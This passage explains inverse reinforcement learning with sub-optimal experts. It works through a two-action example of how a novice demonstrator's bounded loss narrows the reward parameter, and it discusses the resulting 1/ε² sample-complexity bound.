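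A second, weaker demonstrator can provide some of that missing information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the observer knows a limit on how much value each weaker expert loses. In the two-action example with γ = 0, suppose that the best expert always takes the second action, and that a novice takes the first action 10% of the time and so loses at most 0.05. Then 0.1θ is at most 0.05, so θ lies between 0 and 0.5. Without the novice, the only upper limit on θ would come from the assumed range of rewards.

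But the observer must now estimate how often the novice takes the first action, so the slower rate applies again. A standard error of 0.05 in the upper limit takes 900 observations of the novice, and halving that error takes 3,600. Poiani and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same 1/ε² dependence. Their bound also grows in inverse proportion to the smallest probability with which the weaker experts take their actions.
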